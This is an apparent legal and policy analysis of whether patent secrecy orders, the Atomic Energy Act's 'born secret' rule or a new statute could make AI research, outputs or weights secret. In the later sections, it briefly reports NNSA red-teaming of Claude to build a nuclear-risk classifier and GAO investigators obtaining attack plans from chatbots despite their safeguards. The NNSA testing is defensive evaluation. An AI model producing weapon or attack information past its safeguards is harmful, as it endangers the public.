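- In *Clark v. United States* (2014), the inventor had no lawyer and could not identify any secrecy order against him.
- In *Damnjanovic v. Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors had been under an order covering a defence against heat-seeking missiles. By the time they argued that it had violated their right to speak, the government had lifted it. The court held that the injury was in the past, so they no longer had standing to seek a ruling on the issue.

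The second case shows how hard it would be to get a court decision. Inventors who wait until they can speak freely may be too late to sue. If they sue earlier, they have to keep the invention secret during the case and may lose because of the state secrets privilege. The government can also lift the order to end a suit it might lose. Nestor points out that another challenge could be under seal, so outsiders can't be certain that there hasn't been one.

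A John Doe order would be the best secrecy order to challenge, because it is a prior restraint on information that the government did not produce. Nestor thinks that the Act as a whole may well be constitutional, since some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a ban, but that an individual private inventor could have a strong case.

### The reach into AI

The Act does not exclude AI inventions. If a company applied to patent a way of training models to find software vulnerabilities, the USPTO could refer the application to the Defense Department, which could have it kept secret.

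But the Act does not require anyone to apply for a patent. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never enters the screening process and can still publish the method later. For example, officials could have imposed a secrecy order on Anthropic over the HAWK attack only if the company had tried to patent it, which it had little reason to do.

AI companies have good reasons to prefer trade secrets anyway. A patent discloses to competitors how a method works, and it may be hard to prove that a rival is using it in its own data centre. It is less clear how often companies choose secrecy for these reasons. *How trade secrets, green tech, and Asia’s rise redrew the 2024 USPTO patent map* (Buntz, 2025) suggests that trade secrecy might explain why AI patents had grown less than expected. But the head of the patent data firm IFI Claims told Buntz that the fall in machine-learning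 patents probably reflected a change in how they were categorised.

Even when AI researchers want a patent, they can often publish first. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply for a patent, and officials are unlikely to impose secrecy on something already public. The NSA's director said in 1979 that an inventor who had published in an academic journal would have faced "no question of a secrecy order". Inventors who publish first can lose patent rights in Europe and China, so a careful company would file before it published. But filing does not itself prevent publication. In 1979 and early 1980, applications waited roughly 41 to 64 working days just for screening, and an AI researcher could easily publish a paper in that time.

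An order would also do little to stop a method from spreading if several laboratories were close to finding it. If the government ordered one company to keep a method secret, a competitor that discovered it independently could still publish it, because the criminal penalty applies only to people who know about the order. An order would not require anyone to protect model weights from theft either, although a thief might learn more from the weights than from the patent application.

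The government could therefore use the Act to keep an occasional AI invention secret, but it would be a poor way to keep a whole field secret, because companies could respond to frequent orders by filing fewer patent applications. The orders would most affect inventors who depend on patents to attract investors or license their work, such as universities and small defence companies.

No public record identifies an AI or machine-learning patent application that the government has ordered secret. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the published statistics on new orders list the agencies behind them and the types of order, but not what the inventions are. The Navy and the Air Force could well have obtained orders on AI systems developed for them, particularly among the hundreds they requested in 2024. An outsider would probably learn of such an order only after the government lifted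 it and the patent appeared.

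## How does the "born secret" rule for nuclear information work, and does it already cover some AI models?

Under the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whereas classification and patent secrecy orders start with an official's decision. The rule probably covers some text that an AI model could write, such as an accurate, unpublished nuclear weapon design, and it might cover a model that had memorised such a design. But no court appears to have applied the rule to AI, and the government would usually struggle to prove that a developer had the state of mind the Act requires.

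### What the Act makes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The 1954 Act, which replaced it and is still in force, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons
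2. producing "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
3. using that material to generate energy

The definition leaves out only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Under the 1946 Act, they could release data only if publication would not "adversely" affect the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act lets them release any data that poses no "undue risk". *Security Classification of Information* explains that the test changed partly because American companies needed the information to build nuclear power stations.

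Under the "born secret" rule, all information within the legal definition is secret until an official releases it, no matter who owns it. Ordinary classification works the other way, with information becoming secret only when an official classifies it. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home might therefore lack the security clearance needed to keep her own notes.

Congress chose such a broad rule partly because it could not find a narrower one that worked. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have controlled technical information but left basic science open, and nobody could draw a clear line between the two. Experience also suggested that early secrecy could matter greatly. In 1940 American physicists held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and turned to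 heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

In practice, the Energy Department makes a decision before it treats private information as secret. The department's current regulations, in the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, require the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to determine in writing whether information that someone in the United States generated without a government contract is Restricted Data. Neither can delegate the task. Under a companion rule, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, the department must announce each determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details.

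The department made its first determination under this procedure in June 2001, about a laser method of enriching uranium. A prosecutor could argue that a determination only confirms a status the information has had since its creation. But a defendant who had never received one could reply that the department had not followed its own rules.

### Penalties and injunctions

The Act does not punish people for discovering nuclear secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who shares Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who shares it without that intention, but with "reason to believe" it will have either effect, can get up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Acquiring the data is a separate crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

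Government employees, contractors and contractors' staff face a stricter rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, they break the law if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. Prosecutors need not show that they expected any injury. The provision also covers former contractors, so it could matter to companies like OpenAI that have worked for federal agencies. It is unclear whether a court would apply it to information unrelated to their contracts.

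The U.S. Code also lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to. This is probably the most important power for an AI model, because thousands of people could download the weights before a prosecutor won a conviction.

### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

Officials have usually been able to stop private publication and research by asking. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed, at the request of the Atomic Energy Commission. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges after the commission asked them to. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from disclosing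 Restricted Data.

That case began in February 1979, when the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and he said that everything in it was already public. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did little to protect the country and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

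The magazine sent the Energy Department a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day.

The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that the article would reveal "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, a writer can create a secret by combining public facts, for example by showing that pieces of a design published in three different journals fit together, when no reader had noticed this before.

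In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction banning publication of the disputed passages until a full trial. Bethe, whose own article the government had censored, wrote in testimony for the government that the manuscript described the essential design of hydrogen bombs and that he knew of no public source for the ideas. Warren accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting years on designs that would not work. At the time, 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb.

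Warren then weighed the harm of wrongly banning the article, which would violate the magazine's rights but could be corrected later, against the harm of wrongly allowing it, which could irreversibly "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He likened the article to a wartime report of troop movements. The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government could stop a newspaper from publishing such a report.

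Warren also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. He noted that those documents were three to twenty years old, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute had banned their publication. But he added that he could have stopped Morland's article even without the Atomic Energy Act.

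Warren's comparison of mistakes is less persuasive than it looks because it leaves out how likely the article was to cause a war. A judge who weighs any chance of annihilation against a ban on one article will always choose the ban. Government lawyers could use the same argument to suppress almost any AI research they linked to a catastrophe, however weak the link.

The secret came out within months. Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. Meanwhile, Warren answered the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a classified opinion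 that the defendants were not allowed to read.

The government then dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether Warren was right. The 1 October entry in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is a single word, "dismissed". *The Progressive* published the article in November.

The case therefore left one trial judge's provisional decision, which no other court has to follow. The decision is still useful to the government because Warren held that a magazine "communicates" Restricted Data by publishing it, and he applied the Act to people who had never promised to keep a secret. But he did not have to decide whether combining public facts is enough to create a secret, because he found that the article contained important concepts that were missing from the public literature.

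### The student who designed a bomb

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He reasoned that if a below-average physics student could do it, almost any intelligent person could, so the government needed to guard plutonium better.

Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute. If so, his case would be a better precedent for AI than Morland's, since Phillips interviewed no insiders and a model would often be working from public sources too. But the claim is unconfirmed. Zhang and Henderson identify no order, official or document behind it, and *Security Classification of Information* does not list Phillips among the disputes over privately produced Restricted Data. That list may be incomplete, and officials might have warned him informally. The claim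 also seems inconsistent with the born secret rule, because if the design was Restricted Data, it was secret as soon as Phillips wrote it, without anyone having to classify it.

### Could an AI model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. The definition supports them because it does not depend on who or what produced the data. An accurate, unpublished weapon design is Restricted Data whether it comes from a physicist or a chatbot. But much of the information a chatbot has about nuclear weapons is physics that the government declassified long ago, and a design that could never work might not count as weapon data.

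They also think developers could very probably be liable when a model puts such instructions together entirely from public sources. This is too confident, because it depends on a question that Warren left open. The Energy Department's regulations are also more cautious. Its classification office can treat new information on a subject the department has already declassified as Restricted Data, but not if that information is already widespread in the open literature.

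The Act punishes a person who communicates the data, and a model is not a person, so when someone uses a chatbot online, the obvious defendant is the company whose servers send the answer. If someone runs an open model on their own computer and gets it to design a weapon, nobody has sent them the answer. They have created Restricted Data, much as Phillips may have done, but merely having it would not be a crime. The government would have to base its case on the release of the model itself.

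**Whether sharing model weights "communicates" Restricted Data** is a harder question, because a person who reads through billions of numbers learns nothing about bombs. But the Act also covers anyone who "transmits" a document, plan, model or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. In 1946 a "model" would have meant something like a scale model, but "information" seems broad enough to include a file of weights. A court would surely say that someone who emailed an encrypted blueprint along with the password had transmitted the blueprint, and sharing a model that recites a weapon design in response to a simple prompt is not very different.

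Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. That is plausible if a model has memorised a secret design, but much less so if it arrives at the design after days of calculation with physics software. Warren mentioned that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor's result might have been secret, but it would be absurd to classify the knowledge of physics he used to reach it.

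A model trained on much of the internet could have memorised Restricted Data without its developer knowing. According to the eCFR, a leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, and the open literature may contain information that is still secret. The developer would find it hard to check whether the model had done so, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether public information is secret or accurate. The clearest case for applying the rule to a model would be a copy of a commercial model that a weapons laboratory had retrained on its own designs. That copy's weights could be Restricted Data without anyone deciding to classify them.

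A ban on releasing weights might also survive a constitutional challenge more easily than a ban on publishing an article. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, although the courts have not settled how far the amendment protects software.

Zhang and Henderson think a filter might change the answer for a closed model, which users can reach only through the company's servers. If the company can stop the model from revealing nuclear secrets, perhaps only the outputs are born secret, and not the model. This makes practical sense, but the Act doesn't draw that distinction. If the weights incorporate a secret design, a filter doesn't remove it, and only makes the company less likely to communicate it to a user. The company could still have a problem if it sent the unfiltered weights to a cloud provider or gave its own engineers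 access to them.

Filters also fail. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards. This does not show that the models could reveal a secret weapon design, but a company could hardly rely on a filter as a complete legal defence.

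Intent is the weakest part of the case against developers. No major AI company wants to help a foreign country build a bomb, so prosecutors would have to show that the company had reason to believe the data *would* injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson point to Anthropic's public warnings that advanced models might soon pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also note that once the government had proved the information was dangerous, Warren seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to believe its article would cause harm.

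But a general warning that future models might be dangerous is poor evidence that a company expected a particular model to reveal a particular secret. If courts treated it as enough, companies would have a reason to stop testing their models or to withhold the results. The editors of *The Progressive* had far more specific notice, because Energy Department officials had read the article, told them that it contained Restricted Data and explained why they thought publication would help other countries. A developer that released a model after a similar warning would be in serious legal trouble. Without such a warning, it would have a good defence against prosecution and probably against an injunction, unless the stricter rule for contractors applied.

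The rule is also limited to nuclear information. It does not cover a cheaper training method or an attack on a signature scheme like HAWK, and Congress would have to pass a law to make AI research in general born secret.

### How the government and developers test for nuclear risks

A developer that wants to obey the Act cannot easily tell whether a model's answer contains a nuclear secret without knowing the secret, and officials cannot simply share the secret with the developer. Anthropic has worked on this problem since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called it a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological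 risks.

NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company's staff. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that flags worrying conversations.

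The NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real data because the agency had to protect its secrets and the company had to protect its users' privacy. Instead, they generated hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Those figures imply that almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Almost no prompts from real users are harmful, so a classifier that did well on this test could still raise many false alarms.

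In 2025, Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged people discussing news from the Middle East, although a second system, which looked at several flagged conversations together, classified those conversations as harmless. It also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging evidence about how well the company can detect misuse. But Anthropic's account does not include what the NNSA learned about Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, which an outsider would need to judge whether the model contained Restricted Data.

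Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But Zhang and Henderson think private conversations with the government might work for only a handful of large companies. They want officials to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Act, and to give smaller developers a clear way to have their models evaluated. They consider this especially urgent for open models, because nobody can take the weights back after release.

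The government's newer testing arrangements have not clearly met that need. The classified test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measures cyber capabilities, not knowledge of nuclear weapons. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme, but that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The programme's framework is unpublished, so small developers would have to ask the government whether it includes a nuclear test they could request.

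## Could AI research be made secret by law from the moment it is done?

Congress could make some AI research secret by law from the moment it is done, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon data. It has not, and the president probably cannot do so alone. Courts would be more likely to uphold such a law for model weights than for research papers, where the rule against prior restraint would be an obstacle.

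### The security case for secrecy

Much of the progress in AI comes from ideas, and a rival can copy an idea far more cheaply than a data centre. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, thanks to better methods. On that trend, a rival who stole two years' worth of insights could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

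Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this with export controls on chips in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He guessed that the controls had roughly tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories and complained that American companies were leaking algorithmic insights worth just as much.

These insights are also harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep its weights on a few well-protected servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain them. The experts they consulted thought human spies and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures were a serious risk at every level of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Even a crude theft can succeed. According to an indictment that Aschenbrenner describes,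 a Google engineer copied AI trade secrets into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

The weights Aschenbrenner most worried would be stolen were those of a model that could do AI research itself. If China stole them, it could use the model to catch up quickly, even if it had been years behind. He thought an American lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would force both countries to skip precautions. On this view, secrecy protects people from accidents as well as from China.

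In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. In their earlier research, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. Harris and Harris also argued that the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does, because Chinese agencies can spy on American companies, which American agencies are not allowed to do.

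Most of the report's evidence comes from unnamed sources, and parts of the report are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how common such thefts are. But the motive is obvious and at least some thefts are well documented, so it would be reasonable to plan for a determined attack without believing that every laboratory has already suffered one.

### What the advocates of security ask for

None of these three works calls for a law making AI research born secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection but recommend none in particular. Their levels range from ordinary good practice to isolated facilities with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, strict vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think companies might need government help to reach the top two levels, but this help could consist of background checks and technical advice.

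Harris and Harris want better security and aggressive counterintelligence, whether or not the government starts its own project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They would prefer good private background checks to official security clearances because they think clearances take too long. They conclude that the government could not hide the existence of such a project because its data centre would use too much electricity.

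Aschenbrenner came closest to asking for classification. He wanted researchers to work in secure government-style rooms, with clearances, constant monitoring and the threat of prison for leaks, and he thought AI secrets deserved the same protection as bomber and submarine designs. But he named no statute that would impose this on private companies. In June 2024 he also predicted that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say with confidence whether he was right. Chinese companies have kept close to the frontier, but Harris and Harris acknowledge that one of these companies, DeepSeek, has made important advances of its own.

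In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Despite the name, the recommendation was about funding and building the technology rather than keeping it secret. It could still have led to a great deal of classification without a new statute, because officials can already classify research that the government commissions.

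A more limited law could address some of these concerns. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 already makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with up to 15 years in prison if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. It doesn't stop a company from publishing its own methods, and it does little about a researcher who carelessly explains one to a friend. A born secret law could cover both cases, but it would also apply to people who haven't stolen anything and don't work for an AI company.

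### Did officials plan to classify AI mathematics?

The best-known claim that the government considered such secrecy comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups. In December 2024 he described meetings with Biden administration officials that May. He recalled objecting that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the cold war, making research in them disappear from public view, and would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if necessary. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he found the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and that they helped persuade him to endorse Donald Trump.

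This is one participant's recollection. His business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave a milder version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz said he told a White House official that regulating AI models would amount to outlawing mathematics. The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official claimed the government had this power but did not announce a plan to use it.

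Horowitz's account makes it more likely that someone made such a remark, but it is not independent confirmation, because the two men run the same investment firm and Horowitz was speaking 14 months after Andreessen made the story famous. Neither named the official. Andreessen also had a political stake in the story. He had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which introduced the interview. He and his wife were also small investors in the outlet.

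Others have added little to Andreessen's account. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded "True" to a clip of the interview in March 2026, according to the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026), but there is no sign that he attended the meetings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's claim that officials wanted a few large companies to control AI under government protection. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and had never heard anything like that, but he did not address classification. No Biden official seems to have confirmed the remark or given a detailed account of the conversation.

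If an official did say it, they exaggerated the history. The Atomic Energy Act restricted only part of nuclear physics, and officials later released much of that. Physicists continued to publish on most of their subject. The Biden administration left office without proposing to classify AI research, so the remark is better evidence of how one official thought about the government's powers than of a policy.

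### Why the president would need Congress

Mark and Scher, who favour classifying dangerous AI research, think that no existing statute allows it, mainly because of the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims authority over a matter of great political or economic importance, this doctrine has courts look for a clear grant of that authority from Congress rather than accept a vague phrase in an old law.

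The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had told states to cut emissions partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. It relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorise the agency to reorganise the energy market. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have good grounds to think a court would treat secrecy for the whole field as a major question.

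The Defense Production Act of 1950, the existing law that is most tempting to use, is poorly suited to making AI research secret. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, stop people hoarding scarce materials, and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher point out that Congress designed these powers to increase the supply of things the country needs. Model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them, and a power to demand information about research does not include a power to forbid its publication. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Nobody challenged his order in court before President Trump revoked it, so no judge has decided how far the Act extends to AI.

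Government lawyers might reply that judges should read the president's powers more broadly when national security is involved. That argument could help defend a narrow, temporary order, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent rule covering thousands of private researchers, especially since Congress has written separate secrecy laws for patents and nuclear data and could write another for AI.

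Congress does not appear to be considering one. No bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to propose classifying private AI research, and the closest bills have other purposes:

- The Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act would restrict trade in AI technology and research collaboration with China.
- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft.
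- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing.

### What Congress could borrow from the Atomic Energy Act

Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready model because it applies no matter who did the research. An AI version could cover OpenAI, a professor and a hobbyist, whether or not the government funded them. That would remove the main limit on classification under President Obama's executive order.

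The model is also faster than ordinary rulemaking. An agency must normally send a draft of an important new rule to the White House for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, and then send the final version back for up to another 90. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Getting permission to collect information from companies can take another 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this procedure, because a new generation of AI models could arrive before the agency had finished its rules for the last one.

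A born-secret law would avoid some of the delay, since information would be secret before any official had looked at it. But someone would still have to define the secret subjects and revise the definition as the field changed. An outdated definition could cover methods that were already widely known and miss the important ones.

Congress would also need to copy the Act's provisions for releasing information. The 1954 version told officials to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because progress depends on the free exchange of ideas and criticism. It also let private industry use some nuclear secrets. An AI law without a fast way to declassify old methods would soon cover techniques that foreign students learn in their first year of university.

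### When the government can stop publication

A statute would give the government the authority to make AI research secret, but it would still conflict with the First Amendment. The basic rule, from the Supreme Court's 1931 decision in *Near v. Minnesota*, is that the government generally cannot block publication in advance. Minnesota allowed judges to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and officials used the law against Jay Near, whose paper had accused them of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four, holding that the state could punish Near for libel after he published but could not stop him from publishing. It left room for a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

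The government lost the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 by six votes to three, and the ruling made those exceptions look very narrow. In its joint opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden. The test that Mark and Scher apply comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who thought that disclosure had to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people before a court could block it.

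A paper describing a cheaper training method would probably fail this test, because the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. A paper with working instructions for shutting down a power grid would come much closer to passing.

Mark and Scher also thought in 2025 that the government would lack hard evidence. Everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon could do, but nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The evidence that AI models have dangerous abilities is now stronger. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing in June 2026 that he had been told Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Social media users wrongly took this to mean that the NSA had confirmed a breach. A judge who heard testimony about such abilities might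 readily believe that a model was dangerous, but the government would still have to connect that danger to the publication of a particular paper.

A new law would remove one objection to banning publication. Three of the six justices who ruled against the government in the Pentagon Papers case stressed that Congress had not authorised the courts to impose such a ban. The Atomic Energy Act removed that objection in *The Progressive*, the 1979 hydrogen bomb case. A similar AI law would do the same, and Congress could strengthen it with detailed findings about the dangers of particular kinds of research. But Congress cannot lower the constitutional standard by statute.

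Lawmakers might instead try to avoid the rule against prior restraint by punishing researchers only after they published. The threat of ten years in prison would deter most people as effectively as an injunction. Courts would probably still treat the law as a restriction on the content of speech and apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly written to do so.

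The government's best precedent under that standard is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could support limits on releasing dangerous models, because their harm is also uncertain and in the future. The case is less useful against scientists who publish research papers for the whole world, because the Court was dealing with people who wanted to work directly with particular terrorist groups, and it noted that the law left them free to speak independently.

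### Papers, source code and weights

AI research takes several forms, and the courts have given some of them more protection than others. The main precedents come from disputes about encryption and copy protection:

- In *Bernstein*, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption algorithm. A federal trial court ruled in 1996 that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but it limited its reasoning to source code. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule.
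- In *Junger v. Daley*, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should also consider what the code can do.
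- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios sued a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. An appeals court accepted in 2001 that the program was speech, but upheld an order to take it down because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

Together, these decisions suggest that the government can regulate computer code more freely for what it does than for what it tells a reader. Mark and Scher rely on the same distinction when they treat a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights. Engineers write training algorithms in languages such as Python and discuss them with colleagues. Nobody reads model weights to learn what their author thinks, and the weights are more like object code, the version of a program that a machine runs.

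| Form | Who can read it | Likely protection as speech | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | People | Strong | A method, which the rival must reproduce |
| Source code | People and machines | Moderate, with room to regulate what the code does | A tool the rival can run or adapt |
| Model weights | Mainly machines | Weak or none, though no high court has decided | A finished model |

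The comparison between weights and object code is reasonable but not conclusive, because researchers publish weights partly so that others can study how models work, and a judge might regard that as a kind of scientific communication. Mark and Scher's suggestion that commercial research might receive less protection is doubtful for a scientific paper. The weaker protection for commercial speech mostly applies to advertising, and being paid by a company to discuss science does not take away an employee's right to do so.

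The government therefore has the strongest legal basis for restricting weights, which are also what a thief or terrorist could use most quickly. A secrecy law for weights would change little at companies that already keep them private. It would mainly stop developers from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download. The government has already used export controls to restrict who could use Anthropic's models, in a June 2026 directive that did not make any research secret.

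### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Knowledge alone is not enough to build a nuclear weapon or a frontier AI model. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and a frontier model requires an enormous number of advanced chips. Mark and Scher describe chips as the fissile material of AI and algorithmic advances as its nuclear science. They note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have obtained one.

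It is hard to know how much secrecy contributed to that record. Nuclear material is scarce, expensive and easy to detect, which would have kept most countries and all terrorist groups from building a bomb even if they had good designs. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from obtaining the American design, which the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed. This shows that a law against disclosure cannot replace good security. But a delay of a few years can matter a great deal in a war or an arms race, so Horowitz goes too far in concluding that classification achieved nothing.

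The comparison with nuclear secrecy law is weakest in defining what is secret. Nuclear secrecy law is tied to weapons and certain materials, and a scientist usually knows when her work concerns them. Dangerous AI research has no similar boundary. Congress could define it as any method that makes training much cheaper, but a researcher who tests an idea on a small model might have no way of knowing whether it would work on a large one. Congress could instead cover research on models above a certain capability, such as the "covered frontier models" of Executive Order 14409. But the threshold for those models is classified, and the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. A definition broad enough to avoid both problems would cover much of modern statistics and computer science.

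Researchers are also likely to rediscover AI methods quickly. A U.S. born-secret law could silence every American who found the same method, which a patent secrecy order cannot do, but it could not silence a researcher in Beijing, Paris or Toronto. AI itself makes rediscovery easier. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI was already writing up to half of their companies' code. If a programmer asked a commercial model to speed up a training run and it found a secret method, the programmer could accidentally come to possess a national secret.

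A law passed now would also come late. As Aschenbrenner acknowledged, AI companies published almost everything until a few years before he wrote, including the basic design of language models and the rules for choosing how large to make them. Nuclear physicists also published their basic discoveries before the war, but the government began to control the subject before anyone had built a bomb. Students around the world already learn how to build language models. Congress could keep only new ideas secret, and it would have to separate them from the public ones they build on.

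If AI research became secret from the moment it was done, many of the people doing it would lose access to their own work, because security clearances are normally open only to American citizens. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese nationals make up a large share of the frontier researchers at American laboratories. Harris and Harris regard this as a security risk, since Beijing can put pressure on people with family or money in China. But some of the researchers who lost access would probably continue their work in other countries, including China, and take what they already knew with them.

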